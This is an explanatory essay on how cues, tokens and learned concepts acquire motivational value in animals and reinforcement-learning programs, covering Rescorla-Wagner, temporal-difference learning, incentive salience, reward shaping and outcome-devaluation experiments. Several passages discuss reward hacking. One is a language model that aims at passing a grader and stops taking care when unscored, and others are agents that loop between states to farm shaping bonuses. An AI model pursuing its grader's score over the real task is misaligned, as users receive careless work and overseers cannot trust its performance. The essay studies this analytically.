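# How learned concepts acquire motivational force in brains and reinforcement learners

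## Rewards, values and the question of where new ends come from

In psychology, neuroscience and AI research, a reward is roughly an outcome that a learner will work to obtain. Animals innately seek food, water, warmth, sex and relief from pain. Adult humans also work for money, a good reputation and the proof of a theorem, which evolution is very unlikely to have specified as rewards in that form. A similar gap between built-in rewards and later goals appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Designers choose the score, but what the trained program pursues depends on what it learned during training.

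A hungry person needs no further reason to eat bread, but accepts a banknote because it buys bread. The note is a means, so it should lose its appeal when shops stop taking it. A miser keeps banknotes, counts them and would rather go hungry than spend them. For the miser, the means seems to have become an end, something sought for its own sake.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", he wrote, yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and their desire for it can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. This continued growth is the strongest evidence that money has become an end for them, because a mere means should lose its appeal along with its purposes. Mill thought power and fame were less clear examples, since each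 also brings a little immediate pleasure. He thought people come to love virtue in the same way.

Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and he argued that when people come to desire money for itself, it has become a part of their happiness. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings, and that calling a means a part of the end erases the distinction on which Mill's own theory rests. Moore also accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is worth desiring. Moore's criticism damages Mill's ethics but does not refute the psychological observation that misers come to desire money for itself. Psychologists developed that observation, and Allport (1937) named the idea "functional autonomy" in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. In this empirical sense, an end is whatever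 a learner pursues for itself, whether or not it deserves pursuit.

Mill also noticed that people may "will from habit" what they no longer desire. A miser who keeps counting coins might care about them or might only be repeating an old routine, so his persistence alone does not show that he values them as an end.

### The vocabulary of reward and value

In the laboratory, a tone plays the role of the banknote. An experimenter repeatedly sounds an initially neutral tone and then gives a hungry rat sugar water. The sugar water is a *primary reward*, an outcome that a learner treats as good without having learned to.

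The *reward function* specifies how good each outcome is in itself. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives the example of a person looking for chocolate. The fridge has a reward of 0 and the chocolate a reward of 10, and the person believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9. Opening the fridge then has a value of 9, all of which comes from the chocolate. If the chocolate stopped appealing to the person, that value would fall to 0. But if the fridge itself had somehow acquired a reward of 2, the person would keep opening it for its own sake, and the fridge would have become an end.

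Primary rewards are somewhat less fixed than the definition suggests. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter later fed one group until it was full and disconnected the lever so that presses delivered no food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, because they had eaten this food only when hungry and had yet to learn that it is less rewarding on a full stomach. When presses delivered food again, the full rats soon stopped. Inborn rewards also probably include more than bodily needs. Rigoli points to very young children, who seek out other people and novelty for no other apparent benefit.

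A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. After training, the tone has a high value for the rat because sugar follows it, even though the tone itself is not food. Engineers often call the part of a program that holds these estimates the critic. A *policy* is the learned rule by which an agent chooses what to do, such as "go to the spout when the tone sounds". A *reward prediction error* is the difference between what the learner expected and the reward, or information about future reward, that it receives. Unexpected sugar produces a positive error, and getting no sugar after the tone produces a negative one.

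Now the experimenter adds a lever that does nothing except sound the tone. If the rat presses it to hear the tone, the tone has become a *conditioned reinforcer*, a once-neutral stimulus that a learner will work to obtain because of its past pairing with reward. This definition applies whether the rat presses because it expects sugar, in which case the tone is still a means, or because it wants the tone itself.

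How to describe the second possibility is disputed. Rigoli argues that the value stored for the tone during training later enters the reward function, so a forecast becomes an end. One can object that this is impossible by definition, because a reward function contains only what is good in itself and a forecast is always about something else. Rigoli finds this objection too strict, since anyone who accepts that learning can change a reward function must accept that stored value can somehow enter it. The dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether the rat in fact has a new end or only an old forecast that it has had no occasion to correct.

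### "Wanting" and "liking"

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts how experiments led researchers to distinguish wanting a thing from enjoying it. Most neuroscientists had long thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produced pleasure. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces show whether they enjoy a taste. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains and expected the signs of pleasure to shrink. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing anything. But when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, and they could still learn to dislike the taste.

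Robinson and Berridge therefore separate *"wanting"*, or *incentive salience*, from *"liking"*. "Wanting" makes a cue or its reward attractive and sought after, as when the smell of a bakery draws in a passer-by. "Liking" is the pleasure of consuming the reward, such as the first bite of the bread. The quotation marks show that either process can occur without the conscious feeling of the same name.

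Not everyone accepts that motivation and emotion are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which genes or learning specify a goal, and that specification accounts for both the effort to reach the goal and the emotion on reaching it. This would simplify what genes have to specify, but the dopamine-depleted rats are evidence that motivation and pleasure can still be separated in the developed animal. A concept might likewise come to motivate behavior without giving any pleasure.

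### A short map of the brain

The dopamine neurons that matter most here lie in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area, and send long fibres forward. One main target is the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, which the review *Neurobiological Consequences of High-Fat High-Sugar Diets on the Mesocorticolimbic System* describes as a hub that translates motivational signals into behaviour. Fibres also run to the prefrontal cortex and to the amygdala, a cluster of cells in the temporal lobe that plays a large part in learning what cues predict. Researchers link the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, to judgements of how much a particular outcome is worth. Rigoli reviews evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the dopamine pathway to the accumbens all contribute to conditioned reinforcement.

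The hypothalamus and brainstem are older structures that lie below these. The hypothalamus helps regulate the body's internal state, partly through hormones, and so shapes drives such as hunger. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and its lower part combines taste with signals from the gut. According to *Homeostatic-related peptides injected into the rat nucleus accumbens alter palatable eating*, rats whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected still adjust how much they eat according to hunger and taste. Some evaluation of food therefore needs no cortex and presumably no concept of food.

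A single brain region can have more than one function. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reports that the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex contain small "hotspots" that can amplify "liking", next to tissue with other functions.

### Programs that learn from reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. An agent learning chess might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, but the value function learns to rate positions with an extra queen highly because they tend to lead to wins, and the policy comes to favour moves that reach them. In designs with a separate critic, a rise in the critic's estimate strengthens the move that produced it long before the game ends, roughly as the tone strengthens the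 rat's lever pressing.

Once training is over, the designers can switch off both the reward and the critic, and the policy will still choose moves. If they then changed the rules so that the side with fewer pieces won, the frozen policy would keep trying to capture queens. Its behavior would show no attachment to winning, though it would be odd to conclude that the program loves queens.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in two main stages. In the first, the model reads enormous quantities of text and predicts each next word or fragment of a word, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the correct continuation more probable. No one sets the model a goal beyond prediction at this stage, but predicting human writing well requires some representation of what people write about, which includes honesty, flattery and how examiners mark.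 In the second stage the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a *grader* scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests on computer code, or another model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely and low-scoring kinds less so. (Developers usually also have the model imitate good sample answers before the scoring begins.)

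A rat tastes the sugar it gets as a reward, but a language model need never observe its score. The training algorithm uses the score to set the size and direction of each change to the model's weights. High scores in training therefore don't prove that the model represents the score, let alone pursues it. The model may pursue the score or something that correlated with it in training, or it may have learned a set of routines with no single aim.

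### What plays the part of reward in a person

A program's reward function is a line of code, but it is much less clear what a person's reward function is. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) attributes this difficulty to two demands on reward. It has to be simple enough for inborn circuits to produce, since it drives learning from the start, and it has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

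One view identifies reward with inborn signals triggered by food, sex and injury. On this view, a $20 bill has value only because it predicts those signals. But science and love also become mere means of setting off the signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that sets them off directly, which researchers call wireheading. The rival view identifies reward with achieving goals that people have acquired, such as their children's flourishing. This fits how people talk about themselves, but it leads to a regress, because learning a new ultimate goal seems to require some standard by which to learn it, and the ultimate goal was supposed to be that standard.

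De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about basic value, a quantity the mind tries to track, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance and not distance itself. An agent of this kind would have no reason to press the button, because it would only be deceiving itself, and de Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational AI system built this way would not wirehead. This holds only if being rational includes knowing that the signal is only evidence, which a simple learner that adjusts its estimates to whatever signal arrives does not know. De Font-Reaulx grants that learning goes wrong when the signal misleads systematically, as when healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sweetness.

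On this account, nothing is purely a means or purely an end, because all motivation aims at the same hidden quantity. Even so, an experimenter can test whether a learner stops seeking a tone that was paired with sugar once the sugar is no longer rewarding.

### Three questions for the evidence

Learning rules built on prediction error describe fairly well how a tone acquires value from a reward. It is harder to explain how a *learned concept* does. A learned concept is a pattern of activity, built up by experience, that stands for a thing, property or situation, and genes can hardly specify in advance a pattern that does not yet exist. Rigoli imagines a person who wins social approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person's brain might infer that these have "respecting tradition" in common, and pursue that in new situations.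 Rigoli calls the suggestion speculative.

The same example raises the question of which representation gains value when several fit. Approval followed respect for tradition, but it followed pleasing one's parents and fitting in with the neighbours just as reliably. The three stop coinciding only when the parents move away or the neighbours change their customs, and by then the learning has happened. Pairing with reward doesn't by itself determine which representation gains value. A rat that already expects food from a tone learns little about a light later added to the tone, an effect psychologists call blocking.

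*Outcome devaluation* is the standard way to test whether the value survives once the original reward is gone. The experimenter makes the reward worthless after training, for instance by pairing the sugar with sickness, and checks whether the animal still pursues what used to lead to it. An animal that stops was after the sugar. If it continues, the tone may have become an end, but habit or an uncorrected forecast could also explain the result, so the design of the test matters. Conditioned reinforcers generally lose their force when the learner repeatedly meets them without any primary reward, which looks more like a forecast being corrected than an end valued for itself. Rigoli adds that seemingly extinct responses to cues often return in a new place, and that the same may hold for acquired ends, though nobody has tested this properly.

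Whether a learned aim lasts after the rewards stop matters in practice to people who train AI systems, because a deployed system usually runs without its grader. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software and scores it with automated tests. As long as the tests are good, a model that aims at working software will score the same as one that aims at passing tests or one that aims at whatever it believes the grader rewards. When a customer later asks for a program and supplies no tests, the model that aims at working software still has a reason to take care. The model that aims at the grader's reward doesn't, unless it suspects that someone is still scoring it. The developer wants the aim of writing working software to outlast training and any mistaken aim to stay open to correction, but whatever makes a good aim durable may also make a mistaken one harder to correct.

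## How learning rules pass value from a reward to a representation

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the best-known rule for how a tone comes to predict sugar. In its simplest form, each pairing moves the tone's value V a fixed fraction of the way towards the size of the reward:

change in V = learning rate × (reward − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1, a tone that starts with a value of 0 has a value of 0.20 after one pairing. The error on the second pairing is 0.80, and adding a fifth of that raises the value to 0.36. The value reaches 0.49 after the third pairing and 0.89 after the tenth. If the sugar then stops, the reward term is 0, the error becomes negative, and each unrewarded tone removes a fifth of the remaining value.

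Experimenters cannot observe V directly, so they infer it from how often or how vigorously an animal responds in anticipation of the reward, as Sosa and Treviño explain in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026). These responses grow by smaller and smaller steps, as the rule predicts.

The full rule covers trials with several cues. For a cue X,

ΔV(X) = α(X) × β × (λ − ΣV)

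where λ is the reward, usually 1 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The factor α is the *salience* of the cue, roughly how strongly it draws attention, and β depends on the reward. (In the example above, α times β was 0.2.) Earlier models worked out a separate error for each cue. Rescorla and Wagner computed a single error from the total prediction, a change that *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes as slight but critical.

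### Competition between cues

An experiment by Leon Kamin in the late 1960s prompted the change. Kamin first taught rats that a light preceded a shock, then sounded a tone together with the light before further shocks. The rats learned little or nothing about the tone, even though it preceded every one of these later shocks. This was the first demonstration of blocking. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), it ruled out the older assumption that cues gain their associations just by occurring close in time to an outcome.

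The arithmetic is the same for food. If the light already has a value of 1, the total prediction is 1, the error is 0, and the tone gains 0.2 × 0 = 0. Blocking is only partial if the light is half learned when the tone is added. After three pairings, the light has a value of 0.49. If the tone is added then, the two cues share the remaining 0.51 equally, so the light ends at about 0.74 and the tone at about 0.26.

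Suppose instead that both cues are new and equally salient. Each gains 0.20 on the first trial. Their total is then 0.40, which leaves an error of 0.60, so each rises to 0.32 on the second trial and 0.39 on the third, and both eventually level off at 0.50. If the light is three times as salient as the tone, the light levels off at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25, an effect called overshadowing. In all these cases the same food followed the tone equally reliably, but the tone's final value ranged from zero to half of the total.

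The same set of trials can give different results in a different order. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* simulates Kamin's design with food in place of the shock. If the light appears alone first and the tone is added later, the tone gains almost no value. If the two appear together first and the light appears alone afterwards, the light keeps gaining value but the tone's value stays the same, because the rule changes only the values of cues that are present.

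The summed error also leads to the odd prediction that cues can lose value even when food follows them on every trial. Suppose a light and a tone are trained separately until each has a value of 1, then presented together with the usual single reward. The total prediction is 2, so the error is −1 and both cues should lose value. Rats do respond less to each cue after this treatment. But *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* recounts that Rescorla himself noted that the rats' responses later come back. The extra training had apparently masked the original association without erasing it, and a rule that keeps only one number per cue cannot store a masked association.

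In blocking, learning about the added cue resumes if the experimenter gives more food. The rule predicts this, because a larger reward leaves an error to divide among the cues. Dudhabhate and Costa report that learning can also resume when only the sensory properties of the reward change, which a rule that represents the reward as a single number can't explain. Animals therefore seem to learn something about what is coming as well as how good it is. *How common is a common error term?* lists sensory, motivational, temporal and hedonic properties of the reward among the things that an association may include.

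### What decides which concept gets the credit

Salience depends partly on physical intensity, since a loud tone competes better than a faint one. Experience also changes it. Sosa and Treviño describe an experiment by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up towards a lamp, or touched it, when it came on. They did this less and less as the light kept coming on with no consequence, and more when food followed it. Animals are also slow to learn about a cue they have often met without reward, which the original rule, with its fixed α, does not explain. So two animals with identical reward histories can come to value different cues if they had previously learned to notice different things.

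How the learner represents the situation matters at least as much. In Rigoli's example from the last section, a person wins approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. Suppose each kind of occasion has its own feature, all three share the feature "respecting tradition", and all the features are equally salient and start at 0. The shared feature gains value on every occasion, while each particular feature gains value on only a third of them. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the shared feature ends at 0.75 and the particular ones at 0.25 each. A fourth traditional custom, which the person has never tried, then starts with a value of 0.75.

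If a brain had no single representation of tradition, the values of services, clothes and deference would each end at 1, and the fourth custom would start at 0. So the rule can give most of the value to an abstract concept, but only if the learner already has that concept and it is active at the right moments.

If "pleasing one's parents" is also present on all three kinds of occasion, it and tradition each end at 3/7, or about 0.43, and the particular features each end at 1/7. More approval of the same kind will never separate the values of tradition and pleasing one's parents, because the total prediction is already correct and the error is 0. If the parents move away, the value of attending a service drops from 1 to about 0.57, and any later change depends on who still approves.

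Which concept gains value depends on the reward, how salient each candidate is, what the learner already expected, the order of its experiences, and which concepts it had available to represent them. Concepts still compete for value in brains and artificial networks, even though these represent a concept by a pattern across many cells and the learning rule has only one number per cue. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* models each of two cues with its own network of simulated neurons and adds up the networks' predictions to study blocking and overshadowing.

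### How value moves back in time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event with no sequence in time, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning, Pavlov's finding that a new cue gains a response when it is paired with a cue that already has one. If a tone comes with a trained light and no food, λ is 0 and the rule makes the tone lose value. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this problem in the 1980s with *temporal-difference learning*, which replaces the trial with a succession of situations, or states.

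The value of a state is now the total reward that the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(now) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A learner cannot wait for the whole future before it updates an estimate, so it compares its estimate for one moment with its estimate for the next. The prediction error δ is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

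and the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now). A state can gain value in this way because a reward arrived or because a promising state followed.

Suppose a tone comes on, then a light, and food worth 1 arrives as the light ends. The learning rate is again 0.2, and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the light's value is still 0 when it follows the tone, so the tone's value stays at 0. The food then raises the light's value to 0.20. On the second trial, the tone is followed by a light worth 0.20, so the error is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 and the tone's value rises to 0.036.

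| Trials completed | Value of light | Value of tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0.90 |

The error moves back from the food to the tone along with the value. At first it occurs when the food arrives. After long training the food causes no error, and the error occurs only at the tone, which the learner can't predict. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in much this pattern. When several cues are present at once and the learner adds up their predictions, the cues compete for δ just as they do under the older rule.

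The same model produces second-order conditioning. If the light starts with a value of 1 and a new tone is paired with it without food, the first pairing produces a prediction error of 0.9 and raises the tone's value to 0.18. The light loses a fifth of its value on each trial, so the tone's value peaks at about 0.37 after four or five pairings and then falls back towards 0. Value can thus spread to stimuli that were never paired with the primary reward, but in this model it remains a prediction and disappears once experience has corrected it.

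The same prediction error, δ, can also train behaviour. In the actor-critic method that Dayan describes in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a positive δ raises the critic's estimate of the current state's value and makes the action just taken more likely in future.

### Bodily state and the pull of a cue

Theorists disagree about how a stored forecast of reward comes to motivate action. In *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), McClure, Daw and Montague propose that the incentive salience of a situation is its expected future reward. On their account, dopamine carries the prediction error δ, which both trains that expectation and biases the animal towards acting on it.

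They tested the idea on an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, in which rats ran along a one-armed maze to drink sugar water. Rats with impaired dopamine signalling ran slowly but drank normal amounts when the experimenters moved them to the bottle. McClure and colleagues modelled the maze as five states, with a reward of 1 at the goal. The simulated rat considers one step at a time and takes it with probability

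P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

Here m is a scaling constant and b is the strength of the dopamine blockade. If m is 2, the probability of taking a step with δ = 0.5 is 0.73 without the drug and 0.27 when b is 1. The simulated rat hesitates over every step and runs more slowly, although its stored values are intact.

The model also explains why rats on a low dose of a dopamine blocker at first ran normally and then slowed down over repeated runs, as if the food had stopped coming. In the model, fully expected food produces a δ of 0. The drug subtracts b from this, so a normal reward acts like one slightly worse than expected, and the stored values gradually decline. Incentive salience had previously been described only in words, so it was hard to tell whether it predicted such a slow decline.

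But if incentive salience is simply stored value, only new experience of the reward can change it. Animals are quicker than that. A rat that has always avoided a cue for intensely salty water will approach the cue the first time its body lacks salt, before tasting any salt in that condition. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore add a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's present bodily state. It acts when the cue appears and leaves the stored value alone. They give two forms:

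multiplicative: pull = κ × r

additive: pull = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue, and κ is always positive. When the animal's state matches its state in training, κ is 1 and both formulas equal r. For food cues, hunger raises κ above 1 and a full stomach lowers it below 1. If r is 0.5 for a food cue, the cue has a pull of 1 when κ is 2 and almost none when κ is 0.1.

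Multiplication works as long as the cue stays attractive or neutral, but it fails for the salt because no positive multiplier can make a negative value positive. If the salty water has a value of −1, a κ of 5 gives −5, so the animal that needs salt most would find the cue most repellent. With the additive form, the same κ gives −1 + 1.61, or 0.61, and the cue becomes attractive.

Zhang and colleagues reject a negative κ because it would reverse the animal's ranking. If three solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −2, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting one the most desirable. Real animals tend to keep their order of preference when a whole group of tastes changes from bad to good. Adding 1.61 to the values instead gives 1.11, 0.61 and −0.39, which keeps the order.

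Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication can explain reversals as well as most appetites if a stimulus has several attributes, each with its own bodily signal. They score a moderate salt solution at 0.5 for meeting the need for salt and 0 for the danger of too much. A strong solution scores 1 and −1. With a weight of 1 on the need and 2 on the danger, the weighted scores add up to 0.5 for the moderate solution and −1 for the strong one. If the weight on the need rises to 3, the totals become 1.5 and 1. The strong solution becomes attractive, though less so than the moderate one, without any negative multiplier. A reversal therefore requires an added term only if the stimulus has a single stored value instead of separate good and bad parts.

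Either way, the cue has to call up something more specific than a number. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, so a lack of salt raises the pull of salt cues and leaves sugar cues unchanged. An animal that had stored only "−1" for a cue could not tell that salt hunger was relevant to it. Dayan reaches a similar conclusion with a value function that has two sources. One is an ordinary learned estimate. The other treats the cue as a stand-in for the reward it predicts and passes it to an inborn evaluator, which responds at once to hunger or fullness. The inborn route contributes more when the reward follows the cue closely, so those cues should be the first to lose their pull when the animal no longer needs the reward.

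*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out that the κ model doesn't describe learning and that its additive form fits some dopamine responses to salt cues poorly. The paper also discusses an experiment by Aw and colleagues in which animals found food in one arm of a Y-shaped maze when hungry and in the other arm when full. When later given a free choice, they preferred the arm where they had found food while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. An animal's bodily state therefore affects what it learns about a cue as well as how strongly the cue motivates it later, and a cue first learned in a state of need can keep some of its added attraction after the need has passed.

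### A better prediction or a new reward

In all these models, the tone's value remains a prediction of reward, and the tone never becomes an acquired end in Rigoli's sense. The same distinction arises in *reward shaping*, where engineers add rewards to help a program learn a task whose real reward is delayed or rare. The added rewards can leave the task unchanged or turn it into a different one.

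Imagine an agent in a dark box. One step takes it to a lit box, and from there it can either step to food worth 1, which ends the episode, or return to the dark box. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight from the dark box to the food is worth 0.9, because the reward is delayed by one step, while moving between the boxes forever is worth 0.

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 0.5 each time it arrives at the light. Going straight to the food now yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Going back and forth yields 0.5 on every second step, which adds up to 2.63 after discounting, so the best policy never goes to the food. Any reward above about 0.21 for arriving at the light has this effect.

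Alternatively, the designer can treat the light's value as a *potential*, written Φ. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent receives the potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. Let Φ be 0.5 at the light and 0 elsewhere. The step to the light earns 0.45. The step back costs 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, and the round trip earns nothing.

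| Reward scheme | Straight to the food | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Food, plus 0.5 for each arrival at the light | 1.40 | 2.63 |
| Food, plus a potential of 0.5 at the light | 0.90 | 0 |

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in general: adding a reward of the form F never changes which policies are best. The terms cancel because each step adds γΦ for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, once discounted, for leaving that state. If the potential is 0 at the end of an episode, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single step around a loop may still earn a positive extra reward, but no policy can gain by repeating the loop. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, if a designer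 knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards, rewards of the form F are the only extra rewards based on transitions between states that are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from rescaling the original reward.

Subtracting r from the temporal-difference error δ leaves γV(next) − V(now), which is F with the learned value V as the potential. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial value estimates. A potential is therefore a forecast that the designer supplies. If it is wrong, experience can correct it without changing the reward function.

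Money works like a potential for someone who is pleased to receive a banknote and feels its loss when they spend it. They would gain nothing by passing the same note back and forth with a friend. If receiving the note were good in itself and losing it didn't matter, the exchange would be worth repeating indefinitely. A prediction of reward can thus guide almost every choice a person makes without becoming an end in itself. The difference between predicting reward and being an end shows only when the cue and the original reward lead to different choices.

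*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action is preferred. Suppose the agent could also reach the food directly, in one step, for a return of 1. The route through the light is worth 0.9, but a single bonus of 0.2 at the light raises it to 1.1, making the detour the better choice. If the light instead has a potential of 0.2, the detour is still worth 0.9.

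Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of reward on simulated agents that saw only a small part of a 9-by-9 grid and had to reach a goal in the far corner. One bonus rewarded every move towards the goal and did not penalize moves away. An agent could collect about 2 points from this bonus by stepping back and forth between two cells, while reaching the goal gave at most 1 point. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

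Their potential-based rewards had mixed results. On a map crossed by a strip of lava, a potential based on the shortest open path made learning faster. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear gain and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. This happened because the theorem requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, and lava ends it. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava brought an immediate extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brought only about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards came to the same total either way, so the best policy still avoided lava, but agents early in training respond to the reward at each step. On another map, some agents with a shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so shaping rewards can still affect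 which habits a learner picks up and whether it ever finds that policy.

### Learning without stored values

Every rule so far stores a number for how good a cue or state is. *Policy-gradient* methods, the usual choice for training language models on scores, don't need one. They adjust the policy's weights directly, making an attempt more likely if its score is above a baseline, such as the average score of other attempts, and less likely if it is below.

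A very small policy is enough to see how this assigns credit. A program chooses between two replies. Its tendency to choose the first is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is how strongly some internal feature registers that the reply is correct and x₂ how strongly another registers that it agrees with the user. A standard formula turns this sum into a probability p. When the program gives the first reply and scores above the baseline, each weight changes by

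learning rate × (score − baseline) × (1 − p) × x

If both features have an activity of 1, p is one half, and the score exceeds the baseline by 1, then a learning rate of 0.2 raises the weights for correctness and agreement by 0.1 each, because both features were active before the reward. If agreement had an activity of 3, its weight would rise three times as much, which resembles overshadowing. Something like blocking occurs when correctness alone has already brought p to 0.99, since the weight of a newly active feature then rises by only 0.002.

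These effects look like the ones in animals, but the policy's weights are not forecasts of reward. If the designer added 10 points to every score, a critic would have to raise all its estimates, but the policy's weights would change exactly as they would have without the addition, because the baseline would also rise by 10 points. *PhysEDA* (2026) uses this fact in a chip-design task where every episode starts from the same empty layout, so the starting potential is a constant that the baseline subtracts out.

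The simplest reinforcement learning methods for language models apply one score to every part of a long answer. A high score strengthens the step that solved the problem, but also any false starts and polite phrases in the same answer. Over many attempts, these effects average out for features that are as common in bad answers as in good ones, but a feature that regularly occurs with high scores is strengthened whether or not it helped produce them.

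Many systems combine the two approaches. In Dayan's actor-critic scheme, the learner tracks each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the average action in that state. As the learner comes to choose the best action every time, the average rises to match that action's value and its advantage shrinks to 0. Dayan suggests that this is how deliberate choices become habits. The critic still stores a value for the state, but the action no longer depends on comparing it with alternatives.

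A program trained by policy gradient alone may still develop internal estimates of how well things are going if they help it choose actions, even though the training algorithm doesn't require them.

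## Animal experiments on whether a cue is sought for itself

To test whether a light that used to come before food has become a conditioned reinforcer, an experimenter stops giving food and puts two levers in the rat's box. One lever turns on the light for a moment and the other does nothing. Rats come to press the first lever more often than the other, although it never brings them food.

The review *The amygdala* calls this procedure the acquisition of a new response. The response has to be new because a rat that had already pressed the lever for food might keep pressing out of habit. The second lever shows how much the rat would press anyway. Rats also press a little for lights that have never predicted anything, so many experimenters connect the second lever to a cue that was never paired with food.

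In the 1930s, John Wolfe and John Cowles trained chimpanzees to use tokens. Wolfe taught his chimpanzees to drop poker chips into a vending machine that dispensed grapes. They then lifted a weighted handle to earn chips almost as readily as to earn grapes. They preferred blue chips, which bought two grapes, to white chips, which bought one. When some chips bought food and others bought water, they tended to choose food chips when hungry and water chips when thirsty. Cowles's chimpanzees learned new tasks when the only immediate reward for a correct choice was a token they could exchange for food later.

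A thirsty chimpanzee that picks the water token is treating it as a means to get water. The token studies show that a means can motivate a good deal of work, but they give little reason to think that the chimpanzees came to want the tokens for their own sake.

### Making the food worthless

The rat pressing the lever may also be treating the light as a means to food. Rigoli accepts that the basic experiment cannot rule this out, and relies instead on experiments that made the food worthless before the rats saw the lever.

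Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, ran the test with sugar water. After rats had learned that a cue preceded the sugar, the experimenters paired the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats still learned to press a lever for the cue, although they would have had no reason to do so if they wanted it only as a way to get sugar.

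Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, found the same thing with flavoured sugar pellets. They trained 11 rats to expect three pellets after a cue, then split them into two groups. One group ate the pellets for ten minutes and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other group received the same injections but ate the pellets on different days, so they had no reason to link the pellets to the illness. After two or three rounds, the first group refused the pellets.

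The experimenters then removed the food cup and gave the rats two new levers or chains. One produced the food cue for one second after every two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and the sickness made no detectable difference (p > 0.62). With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. However, 12 other rats, the healthy controls in a study of brain damage, also showed no effect of devaluation.

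In another experiment, Burke and colleagues separated the general value of a reward from the memory of a particular reward. They used pellet flavours that rats liked equally but could tell apart. Suppose one light signalled banana pellets and another signalled grape. The experimenters then added a tone to the banana light and a noise to the grape light, and gave banana pellets after both combinations. The banana light already predicted everything about the pellets, so it blocked learning about the tone. The noise came with a pellet that was as good as the one the grape light predicted but tasted different.

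The five rats responded more for the noise than for the tone (p = 0.006), and about as much as for the banana light, so a change of flavour alone was enough to make them work for the noise. In a companion study, published in full in 2008, the same laboratory trained a cue like the noise and then devalued the pellet, and healthy rats stopped working for that cue.

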